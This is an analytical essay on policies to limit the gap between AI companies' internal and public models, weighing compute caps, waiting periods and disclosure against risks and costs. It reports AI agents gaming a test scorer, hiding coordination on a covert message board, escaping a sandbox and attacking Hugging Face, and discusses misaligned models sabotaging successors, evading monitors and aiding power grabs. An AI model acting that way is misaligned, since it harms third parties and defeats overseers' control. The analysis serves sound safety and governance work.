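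The main alternative to a lag is a cap on AI R&D compute, which limits the share of computing power a company may spend on making models more capable. The rest would go to uses such as serving customers and safety research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast AI-driven progress) by a year. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) count anything that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. In their example of a company without a cap, such work uses 66% of the compute.

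A year is several times the delay projected for a 60-to-90-day wait, but the comparison depends on how strict each rule is, and cutting the share from 66% to 15% is drastic. In the formula that Tadepalli takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, progress is proportional to R&D compute to the power 0.45, so the cut multiplies the speed of research by (15/66)^0.45, or about 0.51. The formula covers only the compute used for experiments. A real cut would also leave less compute for training models and running AIs that do research, so it would probably slow progress further.

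In the invented example, the cap's halving of research speed has a large effect immediately. Research starts at about the unaided speed, and by month 24 it runs at 3.6 times that speed, compared with 5.1 times under a nine-month lag. But the cap reduces speed by the same proportion at every stage, while the lag reduces it by a growing proportion. The two speeds are equal by about month 30, at a little over nine times the unaided speed, and after that the lag slows research more. Under the cap, the speed given by the equation still becomes infinite just before month 34.

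The AI Futures Project found the same pattern with its full model. The nine-month rule allows faster progress than the project's compute limits at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. The project considers a slowdown at high levels more valuable because moving too quickly is most dangerous there and capable AIs can help with safety research. This favours the lag if the aim is to gain time late in the process, but the cap is better if dangerous capabilities are close, because a lag has hardly any effect in its first months.

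Each rule also leaves one source of speed unrestricted. A lag doesn't limit experimental compute, so a company can buy more to make up for using older models. By Greenblatt's formula, it would need about 47% more R&D compute to recover the 16% of its speed that it initially loses under the three-month lag. If Anthropic's compute spending continues to grow fourfold each year, and R&D compute grows at the same rate, that increase would take less than four months. This supports Tadepalli's case for restricting R&D compute. But a compute cap still lets staff use the newest and least familiar model for the remaining research.

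elifland and romeo rate compute caps as about equal to lags and freezes or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, to get the cap's immediate slowdown as well as the long-term benefits of a lag or freeze. That is a change from the project's August post, which recommended choosing one or the other. They consider the contest close enough that campaigners should back whichever rule is much more feasible, if one is.

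According to elifland and romeo, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, instead favours blocking internal deployment over reallocating compute. He favours it mostly as part of a system in which risk assessments determine when a company has to hold a model back, and in such a system his preference makes good sense. The AI Futures Project itself gives the example of a company that catches its model trying to align the next one to itself. The project says that slowing down would probably help, but that the company really needs to stop using the misaligned model until it has good safeguards. Restricting internal deployment does that, whereas a compute cap would leave the model in use.

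A lag is nearly as hard to enforce. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a rule delaying internal deployment also needs verified reports on how companies use their compute, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored machines.

### Whether the waits are too short

Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14 days far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that all progress stops during each wait. The trial would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days. He regards both assumptions as favourable to Anthropic, and the forecasting model supports his view of the second.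 Because research continues during the wait, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait adds only 37 days, less than half of his figure.

Amodei's longer waits also fall short of his own standard. His first essay on the subject, published in September, argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is much shorter than that. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, since in their results a 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting and a 60-day wait produces only 2.1.

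Lifland calls waiting periods of 60 to 90 days a good first step, but he wants longer ones. He also disagrees with Amodei, who thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and opposes a pause. Lifland doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. He would prefer to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Someone who shares his view will find all of these waits too short, including nine months.

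Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless OpenAI and other competitors do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. The Straits Times likewise sees the difference between the recommended and adopted waits as a sign of commercial pressure.

The case for a short wait rests mostly on what it could lead to. In The Straits Times, Amodei said that even a limited delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, but he said little else about the size of the effect. For Mythos Preview, the only check before wider internal use was a 24-hour alignment review, so 14 days would at least allow a much longer one. Amodei also argues that once one company shows a practice is workable, job candidates and customers start asking other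 companies for it. He presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start towards rules that he hopes to formalise.

Lifland accepts part of this. He calls the 14-day wait non-negligible and sees value in practising the technique. The AI Futures Project agrees that moderate limits are worth piloting now, because companies and governments need to learn how to run them before they matter most, and because starting early sets a precedent. Anthropic's trial should test whether a company can separate capability research from exempt safety work, as every rule of this kind requires.

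However, a short trial proves little about whether a company would accept a wait that meant losing a lot. A company loses little by waiting two weeks when the older model is almost as good, but it loses more as uplift grows. annawang also starts with a short wait of 10 days, but gives a reason to lengthen it later: more capable models may have faults that show up only over long tasks or when many copies work together, and a short test is likely to miss them.

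## What a cap could prevent

Forced releases and waiting periods burden developers heavily, so the case for them depends on the harm they would prevent. Supporters of a small internal-public gap worry about three harms. A company, or a few people in it, could gain power by using far stronger AI than anyone else has. A company could lose control of an AI that it trusts to build other AIs. The rest of society could fail to respond to AI capabilities because it has never seen them. A cap could help with all three, but how much depends on whether the developer complies by releasing its models or by withholding them from its own staff.

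### Concentrated power

Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that need in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others then install. Or a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in fields such as cyberattack, weapons design and political strategy.

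A cap would mainly limit a developer's exclusive access to its most capable AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes how such access might arise. He expects a company that builds AI as good as the best humans at every cognitive task to keep it secret for some months, for fear that disclosure would cause a public backlash, spur competitors or lead to a shutdown. Only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the system could do. Kokotajlo thinks the company would tell the White House, partly because a president who already knows will probably see a whistleblower as a traitor.

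The people in this group could become dangerous without planning a coup. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear a trial over earlier reckless decisions and ask their AIs how to avoid one. The security team might want help identifying leakers, and the communications team might want help defeating the company's critics. Stix and colleagues warn that a company whose AI research accelerates internally could build up power without outsiders detecting it. Journalists, courts and rival companies would be better able to notice and resist this if they had AI of similar ability.

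A cap that led to prompt releases would give outsiders AI of similar ability to the developer's, but not as much of it. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, as 80,000 Hours recounts, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of its best model at 50 times human speed, which is equivalent to the labour of 15 million researchers. If the company had released the model on the day it was finished, the gap between internal and public models would have been zero. But a government department that could afford 1,000 copies at the same speed would have had the equivalent of only 50,000 researchers, or one for every 300 of the company's.

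Safeguards are another source of inequality. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that insiders may use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the public version's safety filters. Somebody trying to seize power would probably want help with cyberattacks and similar work, which public models are most likely to refuse. These refusals can also hamper defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, its defenders first tried using two of Anthropic's models, Opus and Fable. According to Fortune (2026), the models refused much of the work because of their guardrails, and the defenders switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

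Releasing a model promptly also leaves its developer in charge of its values, even when customers rent it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each have one to three top models, about ten minds will get to decide almost everything. If one of those models has a secret loyalty, a public release gives more people a chance to discover that loyalty, but also puts the model to use in more places.

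An internal-use rule instead limits power by keeping staff from using a new model for AI R&D, which slows the growth of the company's lead. But most of the proposed waiting periods cover only AI R&D, so the leadership could use the model from the first day for lobbying, surveillance of staff or cyberattacks. Of the waiting periods proposed in 2026, only annawang's would prevent those uses, and only until the wait ended, because it forbids nearly all internal use except safety testing.

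### Loss of control

The main argument that closing the gap would help keep AI under control comes from *Beware delaying public deployment*, which describes an AI takeover in two steps. First, a company uses an AI to do AI R&D and develop a more capable successor. Then the company releases the successor to the public. If the successor has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it for AI R&D, and the first step begins again.

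The AI that did the research has already determined its successor's goals before the release, so the release is a late point to intervene, even though the takeover happens in the second step. The AI could pass on goals of its own or a secret loyalty to a few people, so the argument applies to some power grabs as well as to loss of control.

A company might still hope to recognise a dangerous successor and never release it. The essay gives four reasons why this would probably fail. The AI may be able to appear safe in tests, it may outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, competition will make such a useful product hard to withhold, and the AI could escape or somebody could steal and deploy it. The first two reasons assume an AI that is already superhuman in important respects. Testing weaker models before release can still catch many problems.

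*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) calls the same process a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned AI could slow down alignment research, poison the data or reward signals used in training, or sabotage the tests that would expose its successor. It would have many opportunities. By Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

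Humans still decide on the largest training runs and on deployments, and the figures don't show that any current model is trying to corrupt its successors. In its February and March study of four companies, METR examined the narrower danger that agents would set themselves up to run without human knowledge or permission. It found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations like this, but not to make them robust. METR expected such operations to become substantially more robust within months.

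The weaker part of the two-step argument is its assumption that a takeover would happen only after public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* says only that taking over from inside a company requires more capability than taking over after release. A reader of the essay replied that an internally deployed model is much more likely to attempt a takeover. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, similarly argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a smart misaligned model will do harm during training or internal testing. If they are right, there is a stronger case for restricting internal use and a weaker one for early release as a protection against takeover.

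### Why faster release is not enough

Suppose a new model has a dangerous fault. The company's staff would need 90 days of testing to find it, while outside users would need 45 days because there are more of them. Building the next model takes 60 days. The table uses these invented numbers to compare four rules.

| Rule | Public gets the model | AI R&D with it begins | Somebody finds the fault | State of the successor by then |
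|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release after 90 days, no waiting period | Day 90 | Day 0 | Day 90 | Finished on day 60 |
| Immediate release, no waiting period | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 45 | Three-quarters built |
| No release, 60-day waiting period | Never | Day 60 | Day 90 | Half built |
| Immediate release, 60-day waiting period | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 45 | Not started |

Immediate release, which is one way to comply with a cap, halves the time it takes to find the fault, but by then the faulty model has spent 45 days building its successor. The company could scrap that work if it was willing to and could tell which code and data the model had touched. Only the last rule gives people time to find the fault before the research begins. A waiting period of more than 90 days would do the same without any release.

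The benefit of waiting depends on what people do with the time and whether they can find the fault. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from a version that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If no test or user can detect the fault, all four rules fail. A waiting period then helps only by leaving the research to an older model, which is less able to hide its aims and which people have studied for longer. This advantage is small if the older model has the same fault.

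### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence about what internal models do when nobody is watching closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to one internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company never intended to release the model, and only a few staff used it for research.

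In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills in what it thought was an isolated environment. Some of the test tasks may have had no solution, and the agents kept looking for other ways to succeed. They turned a service for downloading software into a secret message board for sharing ways to cheat. They also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, where some broke into Hugging Face.

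METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, examined the week of 7 to 13 July for OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

OpenAI didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, despite having received warnings, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, and on 27 June the staff on call traced suspicious activity to a hacking test but saw no need to stop it. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

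A model that no customer had used harmed another company, and its developer took more than a week to notice. This is strong evidence against assuming that unreleased models are safe. The incident also shows that internal safeguards can be weaker than public ones. OpenAI had not used its system for monitoring models' reasoning in these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In later tests, the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

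However, the incident is weak evidence for a cap. The attack happened during testing, not internal deployment, and every proposed rule allows testing. It is also unclear whether there was a large gap to close. The internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part in the attack, accounting for roughly 5% of the activity by Greenblatt's figures. If OpenAI had released the internal model in June, customers would have used it with production safeguards and might never have seen this behaviour.

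The incident doesn't show a misaligned model corrupting its successor either, though two details come close. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI trained while agents were using an earlier board, so bad behaviour during training may have carried over into later use. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents from a different internal model found code and key material that the first group left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Nobody had arranged for one model to help the other. In both cases the behaviour spread because nobody stopped it in time, which the two-step argument also predicts for AI R&D.

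The agents' motives were much less alarming than those in a takeover scenario. The agents were trying to pass a test, rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, and sometimes refused to take part. Better monitoring and isolation would have addressed the failure more directly than any cap on the gap.

### Abilities that outsiders have not seen

Secrecy can do harm even if the AI behaves well and its owners aren't seeking power. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives the example of an image generator that can produce a convincing photograph of any scene. Anyone with access to it can fool people who don't know it exists and so don't know to distrust suspicious pictures. METR argues that the public has a right to know about such abilities so that it can prepare and give its views.

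*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that illustrates how this ignorance could affect politics, though it is not evidence that events would go that way. In the version 80,000 Hours narrates, a company called OpenBrain keeps its full models for its own research and sells only smaller ones. It releases Agent-3-mini to the public in July 2027. Within a few months, it is running Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and makes a year's progress every week. The public first hears of Agent-4 when a whistleblower leaks evidence that the model may be working against the company.

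In the AI 2027 scenario, a committee of ten company executives and officials has to decide whether to freeze Agent-4, which by then does almost all of OpenBrain's research, while China is two months behind. People outside the company had been debating the effects of Agent-3-mini, the best model they knew about. A cap on the gap between the two models would have forced OpenBrain to release something closer to Agent-4 or stop using Agent-4. OpenBrain could have met a rule that only required regular product launches by releasing the mini models.

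Outside safety researchers need access to the models for their work as well as for information. *Model access for third-parties* argues that comparable access would let outsiders direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour towards making AI go well. If AI does most of the research, a safety group with a much weaker model will fall behind the company's staff, however talented its people are. The uplift forecasts suggest that a lag of a few months could eventually make that difference enormous. The group would also struggle to test whether a safety method works on the strongest models if it could use only weaker ones.

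According to the post, superintelligence will more likely than not arrive before AIs better than human researchers are widely available. One commenter adds that a leading company may restrict its best model to a secret group, leaving its safety staff without access. A cap would also help those employees, provided it counted models that only a few people in the company use.

Critics of release can reply that outsiders could learn what they need without it. A company could publish its internal test scores, explain why it considers its models safe and let its staff criticise that explanation in public. Kokotajlo proposes all of this in his essay for the AI Futures Project, and would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. He estimates that his plan would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the company's safety claims.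 He would keep the weights secret so that terrorists couldn't get them. He used to think openness would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects China's government to learn about a secret project, as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project.

Disclosure alone would be enough for the image generator, since people only need to know what it can do. It would also help a government decide whether to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack. But the current reports are a poor basis for this. Maheshwari and colleagues note that California and New York require reports on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but leave companies wide discretion over what to include. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies report only sporadically, and by their own metrics, how much research they have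 handed to AI, and want a government task force to set a common standard.

Selected access can reveal more than a public release would. A few well-informed investigators are probably more useful for finding misalignment than millions of customers. For its study in February and March, METR got the companies' best internal models, the models' raw reasoning and non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. Customers rarely see raw reasoning and get none of the non-public information. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for finding misalignment than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

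But the company decides how much those investigators see. METR let participants leave its study without any public notice, and it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks to examine a model and share a usage limit with other testers. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was even narrower. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained that the investigators could not query the model behind most of the activity and had to analyse much of the evidence with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice when the first data proved inadequate.

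Disclosure and selected access could replace public release for safety research and much of government, if the law guaranteed them and researchers could do real work with the models as well as inspect them. They would do less for public awareness, because a published score is unlikely to affect voters as much as watching an AI do their jobs.

### Which rule for which harm

The table compares the rules, assuming that the developer complies fully.

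| Harm | Public release as soon as staff use the model | Waiting period before AI R&D | Disclosure or selected access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people have far stronger AI | Reduces the difference in models, but not in computing power or safeguards | Slows the growth of the lead, but allows other uses of the model | Makes abuse easier to notice, but gives few people the means to resist it |
| A misaligned model shapes its successors | Helps outsiders find faults, but usually after the research has begun | Gives testers time and leaves the research to an older model | Helps most if it comes before the research begins |
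| Outsiders can't respond to new abilities | Addresses this most fully, apart from refusals and price | Helps only if the public gets the model during the wait | Serves researchers and officials well, and the public less well |

A cap that lets the developer choose how to comply can't be relied on to prevent any particular one of these harms. If the developer releases the model and starts using it for AI R&D on the same day, the cap does little to prevent loss of control. If the developer withholds the model from both its staff and the public, the danger from internal use falls, but outsiders know nothing about a model that the company could start using as soon as the rule changed.

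If the main worry is a misaligned successor, a waiting period with serious testing is the better choice, and the size of the gap hardly matters. If the main worry is concentrated power, the rule has to cover every internal use of a model and give outsiders computing power and versions of the model without the usual refusals, which an ordinary cap would not do. Of the three harms, a release rule best addresses public ignorance. Patel's proposal to require public release some time before a model is used for AI R&D is the only one of these designs that helps with all three. For a model too dangerous to release, the closest substitute is a ban on using it for AI R&D until outside investigators with a legal right of access have examined it.

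## What a cap would cost

A developer can comply with a cap by releasing a model sooner or by holding it back internally. The harm from earlier release falls mostly on other people, who face more misuse and better-equipped rivals. Holding the model back slows the developer's own research, so the developer bears more of the burden, although everyone who would have benefited from that research also waits longer.

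### Less time for safeguards and repairs

Developers spend part of the time before a release teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, which can make a large difference. OpenAI reports that in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attacker made five attempts with independent chances of success, at least one would succeed 36% of the time with Astra and 93% with Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, but a persistent attacker still has a chance.

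Defenders need time as well. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in testing. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that days later the company gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions. OpenAI says such programmes aim to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers reach them. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that big technology companies now repair hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

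Giving attackers and defenders the same model on the same day would probably favour the attackers at first. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explains why in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An automated attack produces a clear signal when it works, and the attacker loses little when it fails. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve each step.

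The amount of preparation time defenders lose depends on the cap's limit. Anthropic took 105 days to make a Mythos-class model public, so a 90-day cap on the time lag would have given defenders 15 fewer days to prepare. Under a 30-day cap, the model would have gone on sale 12 days before Anthropic's security partners actually received it.

*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts the short-term downside but argues that the balance changes over time. Over one to five years, its author is unsure whether delay helps, because gradual releases show people which risks are real and let many more defenders work on them. Over longer periods, the author thinks delay would probably do harm. If the worst future weapons come from technologies that superintelligent AI invents, today's defences against viruses and hackers will matter less than how well society has handled the whole AI transition.

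The essay also considers the opposite strategy of keeping public models so far behind that defenders always have the largest possible advantage. This might work best against misuse in the near and medium term, but it would be expensive, and companies would have to stick to it for years. If a much stronger model did become public, society would also not have adapted to the models in between. The author guesses that, overall, release looks good to most people unless they care mainly about human misuse over the next few weeks or months.

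That conclusion depends on how bad the worst short-term outcome could be. Slow gains in preparedness can make up for a wave of ordinary break-ins, but not for an engineered pandemic that happens in the meantime.

### A hardened network for $168

Around the start of July 2026, the essay's author judged that catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models was "quite low". Five months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results for two newer models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

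Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI took five months to build. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. Each model started on a connected machine, without login details for the network's Windows domains, and had to obtain an administrator's password hash from the research division. The table combines figures from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

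| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

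Several conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A router misconfiguration let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most companies use. But Zorz notes that better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could have improved the results.

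None of this contradicts the essay's judgement about Mythos-level models, and breaking into one company is far from a global catastrophe. But that judgement can't justify a permanent release rule, which would also apply to every later model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, just over four months after the essay appeared. If other networks were as hard to break into as Zero Energy, attacking a hundred of them would cost about $17,000 in model use. Working safeguards would stop many of these attacks, so the results matter most if a model is released before its safeguards are ready.

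Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic but supports the same conclusion. In September and early November, NCSC officials saw record patching without a matching rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by 24 November the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good basic security would have stopped nearly everything the agency saw. A slower release by the leading companies would therefore have directly affected only part of this activity, since it would not have removed the open models already in use.

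### Biological risks

Extra weeks before release help much less against biological weapons. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in days, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop, manufacture and distribute. IFP, a Washington think tank, warns that some fields may be "offense-dominant", meaning defences can't be ready in time. It points out that existing models can design working viral genomes and do much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols.

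Refusals are more useful in biology than in cybersecurity. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that biology probably favours attackers more, but that refusals can reduce the risk without hurting defenders much. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with a dangerous virus. In cybersecurity, searching a program for weaknesses is the same task for a criminal and for the company that wrote it, and many defenders have complained to AI companies about high refusal rates.

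A release rule could allow a fixed period for security repairs but bar release until the biological safeguards pass an outside jailbreak test. A single deadline for both would be too generous for one risk or too strict for the other. But even good refusals protect people only while attackers have to use the guarded model. If a rival releases an open model with the same biological skills, users can retrain it to stop refusing.

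### Copying by rivals

Developers can reproduce a model's skills through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, partly through resellers that hide where the requests come from. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Fable 5 had first gone on sale in June, so a rival was learning from it within about three months.

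The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development. Their account needs some caution, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. Brookings, another Washington think tank, instead emphasises that Chinese companies have had to find better algorithms and engineering because they have fewer chips. The AI Futures Project takes a middle position, attributing much of China's progress to distillation and to algorithms that Americans discovered. Anthropic treats stopping distillation as one of the policies that will decide whether the United States keeps its lead, but it has a commercial interest in stopping companies from copying its models.

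An early release shortens a developer's lead more if its rivals rely heavily on distillation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese company always matches an American model six months after its release. If the American developer first uses the model internally for three months, the Chinese company is nine months behind the developer's own staff. If the developer releases the model immediately, the Chinese company is only six months behind, so closing the gap shortens the developer's lead by three months. The loss would be smaller if the rival relied mostly on its own research, which continues whatever the release date.

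Copying also makes the cyber problem arrive sooner, because rivals can start making an open version of a model once its developer releases it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that gradual release becomes much harder if defenders are still recovering from Mythos when an open model of the same level arrives.

The agencies recommend that developers defend themselves by detecting suspicious accounts, sharing information about them and subtly altering the answers those accounts receive. Altering answers risks giving worse ones to honest customers whose usage looks unusual. Detection systems also take time to build, and a tight release deadline leaves less of it. *Beware delaying public deployment* still guesses that the benefits of release outweigh the help it gives rivals.

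### Slower research and later benefits

Suppose a developer complies with a 60-day waiting period and its researchers use an older model meanwhile. At the speed they would have reached with the new one, they lose

days lost = 60 × (1 − old uplift / new uplift).

If the new model would raise research speed from 1.8 to 2 times the unaided speed, the wait delays research by 6 days. If it would raise it from 4 to 8 times, the wait delays research by 30 days. By this measure, a single wait cannot delay research by more than its own length, but the delay recurs with each model.

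The public also loses out if useful AI comes later. IFP says policymakers should not slow AI lightly, because better models could speed economic growth and help find cures for diseases. But it argues that slower AI R&D need not mean slower innovation overall, since companies could move staff and computing power to applying the models they already have. In an example from Larsen and Dean, cutting research on capabilities raises the share of a company's computing power that serves customers from 19% to 51%. A waiting period frees no computing power, so it does less to offset the loss in this way.

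Moving fast also causes setbacks, which reduces the net loss from slowing down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The company has also notified more than 100 organisations about the behaviour of misaligned agents. If a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, it might not slow development at all. This is hard to show for waiting periods in particular, since they all allow the kind of testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

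### Less experience before customers arrive

Internal use also tests the model. OpenAI's staff can't use a new model until it passes an alignment evaluation, according to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. But such an evaluation is short and may miss rare faults that longer internal use could reveal.

A fault that occurs once in every 10,000 tasks would appear about once every ten days at a company whose staff give the model 1,000 tasks a day. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, the fault would appear about 1,000 times on the first day. The developer would learn about it much faster, but many more people would be exposed to it, and a serious fault could do a lot of harm before anyone can respond.

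A waiting period that covers only AI R&D avoids most of this drawback, because other departments can use the model from the first day. But the company meanwhile gets no experience of how the model behaves when it does research, which is where sabotage would matter most. Under annawang's stricter rule, the company would have only the safety tests to judge the model by.

### Exempting safety research

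A waiting period with no exemptions also slows safety research. If a new model would double the speed of both safety and capabilities work, forbidding its use slows both equally. People get more calendar time to think and prepare, but safety research doesn't move any faster relative to the capabilities it is trying to make safe. Letting safety researchers use the new model first would give them an advantage, and they could use it to study the model itself during the waiting period.

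Safety research is hard to define. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and a regulator would be at a disadvantage because the company understands its own experiments better. If safety work were exempt, a company would have an incentive to label its research as safety work.

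The project proposes requiring publication so that the regulator doesn't have to classify each experiment. A company would set aside a minimum share of its computing power for safety work and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors. The project suggests starting at about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and raising the share to perhaps 25% if the arrangement works. A waiting period could likewise exempt only published work.

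However, publication would distort the research. Companies might keep their best models and production code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking them, and safety methods tested on other systems may not work on the systems companies actually use. The project would therefore let researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold details, as long as any progress on capabilities became public. Auditors would still have to judge what counts as capabilities progress, but only for the details a company wanted to withhold.

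### Competition with China

Objections to slowing American AI are usually about competition with China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead and that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because China would have no new American models to distil or algorithms to copy. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, written for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts the lead at 6 to 9 months.

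None of the caps or waiting periods would stop American development, so a year is a pessimistic estimate of how long the lead would last. The lead could still shrink a lot. Gould and Bostock project that a 60-day wait would cause a 126-day delay, which is about as long as the lower estimate of the lead. If China kept its present pace, the wait could eventually erase a four-month lead or halve an eight-month one. The loss should be smaller than that, since China would slow down too. The project thinks the US could accelerate again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but the US would have to notice in time. Ho and colleagues' method needed two to three months to detect an acceleration, which is a large part of a four-month lead.

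Parrack argues that America's lead in models matters less than its lead in computing power, which he puts at nine to one and Wang puts at seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the American share of total computing power as 77% and the Chinese share as 12%, a ratio of more than six to one. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that this lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. Tadepalli's formula gives about 1.8. The American company could therefore use a much smaller share of its computing power for research without falling behind.

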